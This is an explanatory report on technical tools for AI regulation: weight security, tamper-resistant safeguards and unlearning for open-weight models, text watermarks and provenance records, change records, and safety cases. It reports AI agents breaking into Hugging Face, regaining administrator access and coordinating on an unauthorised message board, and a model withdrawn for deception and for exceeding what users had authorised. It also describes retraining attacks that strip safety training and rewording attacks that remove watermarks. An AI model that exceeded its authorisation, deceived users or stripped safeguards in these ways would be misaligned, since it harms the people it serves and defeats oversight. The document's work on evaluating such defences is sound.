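A regulator can check whether a company requires two approvals to copy its weights, but can't measure how often a foreign intelligence agency would succeed in stealing them. RAND's lists of security measures have the same limitation, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Hiring skilled attackers to try to break in gets closer to measuring the risk of theft, but they won't have a state's tools or its willingness to blackmail people. How to measure AI security was still on the agenda for a research meeting in April 2026 (National Academies, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026).

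The absence of publicly reported thefts is only weak evidence that model weights have not been stolen. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a certain model, and a 10% chance that the public would hear of such a theft. If no theft is reported, her estimate should fall only to 28%.

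Strong security also limits the outside access that good audits need. Under the draft SL5 standard, someone would have to test and sign an auditor's program before she could run it on the weights. She couldn't take much data away, either. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers per token at 16 bits each, exporting those numbers for a million tokens would take almost two days at 1 megabit per second, even if nobody else used the connection. She would have to do most of her analysis inside, in rooms that ban wireless devices and that only people with the highest clearance may enter without an escort. The draft replaces government clearances with private ones, so the company under audit could end up deciding which auditors to clear.

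## Making released models hard to modify and removing what they know

When a developer releases a model's weights, the only safeguards left are the ones built into the weights, as with a stolen copy. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them to remove those safeguards, so governments would like safeguards that survive retraining.

They also want developers to be able to delete information from a model. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and a regulator may order a developer to remove data it collected unlawfully. Both demands are hard to meet because nobody can identify the weights that store a fact or produce a refusal.

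### Why modest retraining undoes safety training

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. This can account for most of the increase in refusals, because a response that begins with "I can't" nearly always continues as a refusal. The model still has the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, so a little retraining can undo the change. In 2023, Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

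Safety training can reach past the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. This helps against users who try to get past the opening refusal, but someone with the weights can retrain the model's behavior on later tokens too.

### Training against simulated attacks

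Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a defence called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The version meant to remove knowledge about weapons works roughly like this:

1. The developer trains the model so that dangerous text produces random-looking activations, while trying to preserve its performance on other text.
2. It simulates an attacker who retrains a copy of the model to recover the knowledge.
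3. It measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. It repeats this with many simulated attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 retraining steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then ran three of the original attacks five times each, with some randomness between runs. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, no better than guessing. According to the original paper, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original results were within the range of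 the new ones, so they were probably honest measurements of runs that happened to go well for the defence, but an attacker can repeat an attack until it succeeds.

TAR also damaged the model's other abilities, and made it more willing to answer harmful requests outside the field TAR was meant to block.

| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, an exam-style test | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
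| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The defended model often gave garbled answers even to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?".

### Newer tests of tamper resistance

Researchers have since proposed many other defences. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed 15 and divided them into two groups. *Anchoring* defences try to stop harmful retraining from working. *Self-destruction* defences let the retraining work but try to make the model lose its general abilities in the process, so that it is useless to the attacker.

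They applied six of these defences to four models and retrained the results on harmful examples at three speeds, for longer than such tests usually last. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version at 0.528. The best result came from applying a defence called VAA to Zephyr, which then never scored above 0.069. But VAA had already made Zephyr much less capable before the attack, lowering its score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425.

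Zloczower and colleagues attribute these failures to timing. The developer must choose a defence before release, usually with a limited attack in mind, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the individual scores are uncertain, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) varied the attack instead. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which had added defences, and searched for the most effective settings for each kind. They counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a test of general ability. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on the same scale. TAR lowered the worst result from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared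 with 0.45 for the undefended one.

These 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, but smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. Retraining on harmless data also weakened safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may remove them by accident.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. When only 2% of the retraining data was harmful and training was short, a tuned version of one defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. A regulator could reasonably value such a defence as protection against accidents, as long as nobody presents it as protection against a determined attacker. Resisting retraining isn't enough, though. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal activations without changing the weights.

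### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has no knowledge of it to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged every document with at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The stronger filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

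The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This was over ten times as much retraining as the post-training defences withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly defeated one of the post-training defences.

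This is the best published result of its kind among the defences discussed here, but the attack used little compute. It took 17 hours on two H200 chips and about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who uses a hundred times more. The test measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, and even factual knowledge was hard to measure. Someone who always chose the longest answer on the original test would score 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

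The filter's biggest weakness is that users can supply the missing information themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding *circuit breaking*, a second defence that disrupts a model's activations on dangerous subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

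O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user who can find the information with a search tool probably gains little from the model. That is plausible for a simple fact but less so for a complicated procedure. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but needs a model to explain the parts they don't understand. It also notes that high school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and a developer could hardly filter all of that out. Filtering is therefore best suited to specialised knowledge that rarely appears in ordinary text. It also has to happen before training, so it can't remove knowledge from an existing model.

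### Deleting data after training

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model. Suppose the one-weight model from the first section trains on two examples, one pairing 2 with 6 and the other pairing 1 with 4. The weight that minimises the total squared error is 3.2. If the owner of the second example wants it deleted, there is no separate part of the number 3.2 to erase. The developer can retrain on the first example alone and get 3, which is *exact unlearning*, or estimate how far the second example moved the weight and move it back, which is *approximate unlearning*.

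Exact unlearning takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B would occupy a cluster like Meta's for about two months, and new unlearning requests could arrive before the retraining finished.

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a deletion method that takes less computation than full retraining. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 *shards*, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. To delete one record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, which is about a twentieth of the work. The saving shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. If k requests fall on shards at random, the average share of the system that needs retraining is 1 − 0.95^k.

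| Requests handled together | Share of the system to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Sharding also makes the system worse, because each model learns from less data. By the corrected scaling formula given earlier, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on a twentieth of its data would have a loss of about 2.12 instead of 1.97. Combining 20 such models would recover some of the difference, but each answer would take about 20 times as much computation. The developer must also choose this design before training, so it doesn't help with models already trained without it, such as Llama.

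Researchers have proved that some approximate unlearning methods produce a model similar to a retrained one, but Bogen and colleagues say that nearly all of these methods are for models that sort inputs into fixed categories. With language models, developers mostly use further training or output filters to make unwanted answers less likely. Bogen and colleagues call this *suppression* because the information may still be in the weights.

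Several tests suggest that knowledge often remains in a model after it appears to have been removed. An early version of TAR appeared to have reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology to the level of guessing, but the model's score rose from about 25% to over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a different format. Bogen and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on unrelated, harmless text restored knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. A regulator who saw only the first test result would wrongly conclude that the developer had deleted the information.

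### What a deletion order can achieve

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs are suppressed, or the reverse. A developer could delete every document containing someone's phone number, and the retrained model might still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. An image model trained only on openly licensed pictures could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were holiday photos that showed him. A model may also correctly guess someone's illness from data about similar people, even if it never saw that person's records.

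Deciding what to delete can be just as hard. If a woman asks a developer to remove her photographs, the developer has to decide whether the request covers family pictures and pictures in which she appears in the background. A filter that keeps her name out of answers may also need to store the name.

These objections are strongest when an order is meant to control what a model says. If the complaint is only that the developer used someone's data without consent, retraining without the data could satisfy it, provided the developer finds every copy. The law may also accept less than full deletion. It is still disputed whether Article 17 covers trained models as well as datasets, though researchers often assume it does. In a 2019 case about Google, the EU's highest court accepted hiding links from search results in EU countries and did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying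 data.

Bogen and colleagues therefore recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, instead of expecting perfect results. This is sensible for a company that runs its own model and can improve its filters. Open-weight models are harder because users can leave the filters out. An order to delete the whole model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a developer had complied, because tests for whether a model was trained on particular data are unreliable.

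### Evidence for a claim of resistance

Qi and colleagues compare claims about tamper resistance to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer can judge whether that is long enough for guards to arrive. A regulator could require developers to state their claims in the same format. The table applies this format to the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

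| What the claim should state | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|
| Computing budget | 34 chip-hours on H200s for each retraining attack |
| Data available to the attacker | About 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text |
| Skill of the attacker | Researchers using standard retraining methods |
| Known gaps | Information supplied in the prompt, especially after retraining |
| Who ran the attacks | The team that built the models |

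The last row is a weakness. According to a 2025 review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers test them. Someone other than the developer should therefore run the attacks and be free to choose different ones.

Zloczower and colleagues recommend that testers measure harmfulness and general ability throughout an attack, and run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model for comparison. Testers should also repeat each attack and report the best result for the attacker. As with the test score of 0 out of 20 described earlier, 20 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 16%. At that rate, an attacker who tried five times would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

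The stated budget also has to be large enough for the danger. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the budget should allow for cheaper computing and better attacks in later years.

If a developer can't provide this evidence, the regulator should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and judge the release by what the model can do without them. The developer, or preferably an outside tester, must therefore remove the safeguards and then measure the model's dangerous abilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were doing this comprehensively.

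## Marking and tracing AI-generated content

A regulator who can't control how people use a model may still want its output to be recognisable. A developer can hide a statistical pattern, called a *watermark*, in the content or attach a signed record of where the content came from. If the developer does neither, someone else can run a detector that looks for a style typical of AI-generated content.

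### Green-list watermarks

A language model often has several good choices for its next token, and a text watermark leaves its pattern in those choices. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that works like this:

1. Before each token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
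2. It slightly raises the score of every green token, then picks the next token as usual.
3. Anyone who knows the splitting rule can later repeat the splits for a passage and count the green tokens, without having the model.

Someone who writes without knowing the rule will use about half green tokens by chance. For a passage of n tokens, of which g are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − n/2)/√(n/4)

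which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds half. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is 5.7. If somebody rewords the passage and the count falls to 110, z is only 1.4, which unmarked text reaches about 8% of the time.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a passage only if z was above 4. At that threshold, the test wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages, and it caught 98.4% of the marked 200-token passages they generated with a small language model. A university that lowered the threshold to allow a 1% false-positive rate would catch more marked text, but it would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 human essays. *TextSeal* (2026) warns that in legal use a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

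The formula assumes that each token is drawn independently. A person who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green could trigger a false alarm, so the detector should count each repeated phrase only once.

Predictable text hardly carries a mark. The version in the experiment multiplied the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But after "Barack", the model might give "Obama" a 99.9% chance, and if "Obama" is red, that falls only to 99.3%. The more predictable a text is, the closer its green share stays to half, and the longer it has to be for the mark to be detected.

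| Share of green tokens | Tokens needed to reach z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 52% | 10,000 |

### SynthID-Text and its deployment

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, watermarks text by changing the random draw that picks each token. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates using the model's probabilities. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher value wins, and the software breaks ties at random. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance of being drawn, and "grey" gets a 1 while "overcast" gets a 0. "Grey" then wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance rises to 75%. After other words, "overcast" will get the 1 instead, and overall each word still appears half the time. The full version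 runs a knockout tournament with several rounds. The detector averages the values of the tokens in a text, and this average is about one half for text without a watermark and higher for text with one.

SynthID-Text has a mode meant to preserve quality and, according to Nature Asia, another that gives up some quality for a stronger mark. Google tested the first mode by giving marked answers to some Gemini users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. It found no significant difference in the ratings. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google ran this test itself and published only aggregate results.

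Google has used the watermark in Gemini since 2024. OpenAI also built a text watermark, but said that year that it had not released it, partly because even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at its scale. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for all Claude models launched from 2 August 2026, and users can't turn it off. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that by December the company had extended the watermark to many older models. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

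Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, setting the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose caught at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose caught at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Programs that worked, without the mark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Programs that worked, with the mark | 61.8% | 60.7% |

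The watermark changed the prose no more than a different random seed did. On code, the detector did little better than guessing, and at least a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the mark. Even with a more lenient threshold, these detection rates are far below the green-list method's 98.4%. The green-list method biases the model's word choices more strongly, and the older, smaller model in that experiment probably spread its probability over more possible next words. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector, so a company's own detector may do better.

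Outsiders can't easily check a deployed watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried ten versions of a published test that doesn't need the watermark key on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. None detected a watermark. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed beforehand. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern after Anthropic began marking it, while Claude Haiku 4.5, also marked by then, did not. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat an outside test's failure to detect a watermark as evidence that a provider has broken its promise to use one.

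A provider could also give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by finding which key matches. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. Nemecek and colleagues think nobody could confirm this without auditing how Anthropic manages its keys.

### What the theorems allow and rule out

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) shows how to watermark a model so that no efficient program without the key can distinguish it from the original, even if the program can choose its own prompts. The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

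The watermark therefore can't noticeably reduce quality. If it did, *SoK* (2024) explains, a program that measured quality could tell the two models apart. This is good for users but makes auditing harder, because an outside test like Desyatirikov's could never work on such a watermark.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a negative result. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker can't remove it without making the content significantly worse, and show that no watermark is strong under two assumptions:

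- The attacker can judge whether an altered answer is as good as the original.
- The attacker can make alterations that often preserve quality, and good answers are varied and connected enough for such alterations to lead far from the original.

The attacker doesn't need the key or an equally capable model, and the altered answer doesn't need to keep the original meaning. A student who wants to cheat, for example, needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points. The second assumption fails if a question has only one good answer, but such an answer couldn't have carried a watermark anyway.

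This is consistent with proofs that some watermarks survive editing. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) presents a scheme designed to withstand an attacker who changes up to a fixed share of the text, while Zhang and colleagues set no limit on how much the attacker can change.

Researchers disagree about how well the assumptions hold in practice. Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks with a minor loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, found that automatic judges often disagreed with people about whether an altered text was still as good. Their attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% of the time when counting only texts whose quality people had confirmed. However, the study used judges no newer than GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues expect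 both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

Someone with access to a good unmarked model doesn't need either assumption to hold, since they can use that model to write a fresh answer. Anthropic says a complete rewrite removes its watermark. Watermarks are therefore useful mainly against people who copy text without trying to hide where it came from. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks still have uses, such as keeping generated text out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

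### Signed records of origin

A watermark stays with text that somebody copies and pastes. A signed record stays with a file, and it can be far more precise. The most common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records *Content Credentials*:

1. The program or camera that makes a file adds a note to its metadata, such as "made or processed with Claude".
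2. It attaches a digital signature covering the note and a hash of the content.
3. Anyone with suitable software can use the signature to check that nobody has altered the picture or the note.

The signer is usually the company that makes the program or camera, so the record doesn't have to identify the user. Anthropic's credentials, for example, don't identify the user. A signed picture can still mislead, for example if someone uses a camera that signs its photos to photograph a generated image on a screen.

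The main weakness of a signed provenance record is that it is easy to lose. Re-saving a file in another format or taking a screenshot can remove it, often by accident. If a social network discards the metadata when it compresses uploaded pictures, its users can't tell a generated picture from a real photograph that also lost its record. Checking the signature can't reveal the removal, because the signature is gone too.

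A developer can add a watermark to the image as a backup, but Nemecek and colleagues warn that the two marks can contradict each other after somebody edits the file. Google's SynthID can watermark images, audio and video as well as text, according to the United Nations University.

### Looking for machine style

Style detectors don't require the developer's cooperation, so they are the only one of the three methods that can be tried on text from a model that doesn't mark its output. They compare a text with examples of human and machine writing, or measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Anthropic mentions "quietly" as a word that AI models overuse.

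A style detector's error rate is much harder to know than a watermark's because it depends on who is writing. Someone who doesn't know a watermark's key will match it only by chance, whatever their style. Nemecek and colleagues cite evidence that style detectors flag non-native English writers more often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. They also note that users can evade detection by asking the model for a different style, and that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. A website might reasonably use a style detector to estimate how much machine text it hosts, but a school shouldn't punish a student on that evidence alone.

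### What a mark or its absence shows

A valid mark is good evidence of where content came from, but the absence of a mark is very weak evidence about its origin. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that a student copied a 200-token passage from a model that marks its output. At the detection and false-positive rates Nemecek and colleagues measured, finding the mark would raise that probability to about 98%. Failing to find the mark would lower the probability only to 38%, and the student could still have used another model.

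Even a valid watermark shows only that the model was involved. If a woman writes an article in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the ideas are hers. If she asks Claude only to correct the punctuation, it may make too few changes for the watermark to be detected.

Checking a text for every company's mark also raises the risk of a false alarm. Nemecek and colleagues note that each company has its own keys and that no shared detector exists. If a newspaper ran 20 detectors on a human-written text, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 18%. The stricter green-list threshold would reduce that chance to about 0.06%, but each detector would miss more marked text.

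### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Under the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

The companies and people who use these systems have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest must be clearly labelled. People must also be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that Anthropic's watermark doesn't determine the duties of a company that publishes Claude's text.

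The Commission's code of practice, published in June 2026, is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). About 190 organisations have signed it. The code accepts watermarking as one method and commits signatories to providing detection systems.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in their content and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment (AB 853) moved the start date from January to August 2026. The amendment also forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, starting in January 2027. This addresses the main weakness of signed records, which is that they can be removed.

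The impossibility theorem doesn't make the EU duty impossible to meet. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, note that Article 50(2) applies only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. They propose certificates and signed detector reports that document how well a watermark performs, without claiming that it can survive every attack.

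| Task | Tool | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Mark long prose from a hosted model | Watermark | Fair, if people copy it or edit it lightly |
| Mark code and short answers | Watermark | Poor |
| Mark images and other files | Signed record, preferably with a watermark | Good until someone removes the record |
| Tell people they are using a chatbot | Plain notice | Good |
| Label deepfakes | Publisher's own label | Good for honest publishers only |
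| Mark output from open-weight models | Watermark | Poor if the user objects |

Open-weight models are the hardest to mark because the green-list method and SynthID-Text both work in the software that picks tokens, and the user controls that software. Nemecek and colleagues generated both marked and unmarked text from the same weights in their experiment, and any user can do the same. Papers such as *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) propose watermarks for these models. But even a mark built into the weights would have to survive retraining, which has defeated most attempts to make safeguards permanent.

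California's amendment tries to address this by regulating the websites that host models. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer image, video or audio generators that lack the required disclosures. This should make marking more common among new models, but it can't change copies people have already downloaded.

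## Recording components, changes and incidents

A watermark can link a harmful answer to a company's model, but an investigator also needs to know which version produced it, under what instructions and with what tools. Software engineers already keep such records for ordinary programs by listing the components, recording each change, and logging what the program does so they can work out why it failed.

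### Following one model through its records

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant to answer its staff's questions about medicines. The chain downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 past questions and answers. It then writes a *system prompt* (instructions that precede every conversation) and connects the assistant to a stock database and a web search tool.

The company can list these parts in a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable inventory of components and how they relate. Two software formats now cover AI. SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in 2024, has fields for a model's training and limitations, and for a dataset's known biases and collection method. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine learning models since 2023. These lists are most useful when someone finds a fault in a component. In December 2023, Stanford researchers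 reported that LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset, contained links to child abuse images. A company with complete bills of materials could have looked up every model it had trained on that dataset.

The pharmacy can use a signature to check that the downloaded weights are genuine. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a format in which a model's publisher hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes and signs the list.

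*Build provenance* records how a producer made a file. SLSA, another OpenSSF framework, defines three levels for it. At the first, the producer supplies a record of the inputs and the process. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At the third, the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the programs it runs. For the assistant, the record could identify the cloud service that ran the training, the script, base model and dataset it used, and the hash of the resulting weights. SLSA mainly protects honest producers from intruders. A developer that runs its own build service can sign a false record, so a regulator who distrusts the developer would need the training checks described earlier.

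The company can keep the system prompt under *version control*, which stores every earlier version along with who changed it and when.

| Part of the assistant | Record | Where the record breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Hashes and the publisher's signature | The publisher may not have disclosed the training data |
| Fine-tuning data | Bill of materials with a hash of the dataset | The company may leave out a source, or list a web address whose contents change |
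| Fine-tuned weights | Signed build provenance | The company may control the service that signs |
| System prompt | Version control | Staff may edit the prompt on a settings page that bypasses version control |
| Database and search tool | Name and version number | The contents change daily, and a supplier may update its tool without notice |

The records are weakest for the prompt and tools, which can matter as much as the weights. Ansari notes that rules target the trained model, although much of an agent's capability comes from the tools and memory around it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness.

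### Approving a model that changes every week

If a regulator takes six weeks to review the assistant and the company changes it weekly, the approved version will be six changes out of date on the day of approval. If each change independently has a 2% chance of breaking something the regulator checked, the chance that at least one has done so is 11% on that day and 41% six months after the review began.

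The company could repeat the regulator's tests every week, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms. The company should also compare each version with the approved one, not with last week's. If the failure rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, no weekly comparison is likely to detect the change, but after half a year the rate will be about five points higher. Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

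A regulator can instead approve a plan for future changes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and described in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The pharmacy's plan might let it add medicines to the database freely but require the full set of tests for a new system prompt. A new base model or a tool that can place orders might require new approval.

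The plan could also require *staged release*, in which a small share of users get each new version first, and *rollback*, a quick return to the previous version. Staged release finds common faults much faster than rare ones. If staff ask 100,000 questions a day and the new version answers 2% of them, a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 has an 18% chance of appearing on the first day.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes both methods in use. The company gave some employees a model built for long tasks, saw failures its earlier tests had not covered, and paused access. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. But rollback can't undo what a model has already done. During the July incident, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left in shared storage, and OpenAI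 had to rebuild the affected systems.

### Safety cases

Nuclear operators and aircraft engineers have long used safety cases to organise evidence of this kind. A safety case has a *claim*, *evidence*, and an *argument* that connects them. The pharmacy might claim that at most one answer in 10,000 leads to a patient getting a wrong dose. Its evidence could be a test of 3,000 questions with no wrong doses, which puts the error rate below about one in 1,000, and a trial in which staff caught nine out of ten deliberate errors. The argument multiplies the error rate by the one-in-ten rate at which staff miss errors. This assumes that staff catch the assistant's own errors as often as planted ones. A reviewer could challenge that assumption because the assistant's errors may look more plausible.

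The UK AI Security Institute defines a safety case in terms of a system being safe "for a given application in a given environment", and Anthropic adopted this definition for its own sketches of safety cases in 2024. A new tool changes the environment, so the company has to revise the case. Anthropic expected a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

In 2025, researchers from the institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, sketched a safety case for an AI agent used inside a company. The main evidence would come from a team that tries to make the agent steal data despite the company's monitoring. Google DeepMind's safety policy that year called for a safety case review before the public release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities.

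OpenAI extended the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, the guidelines include tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits that would block a run, and monitoring that alerts a person and automatically pauses a run. The guidelines don't cover deployment, but in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

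Critics object that a developer can write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. A well-known example is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the risks behind the fire. AI developers also have less experience with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

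Supporters can reply that a written argument at least gives sceptics specific claims to challenge, unlike a list of test scores. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, which puts the burden of proof on them. A regulator could require a company to write the case before choosing a release date, include the strongest evidence against it, and submit it to reviewers who don't answer to the company. OpenAI's process doesn't meet the last condition, because its own advisory group may review decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

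Internal review can still stop a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed what users had authorised. Mowshowitz welcomes the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He doubts the training guidelines would be enough, but thinks they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. The cancellation is only modest evidence that such reviews are impartial, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the model would not have been good for users.

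### What the logs of the July break-in could prove

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had far better records than most investigators have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the unauthorised message board the agents had used. From these, METR established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

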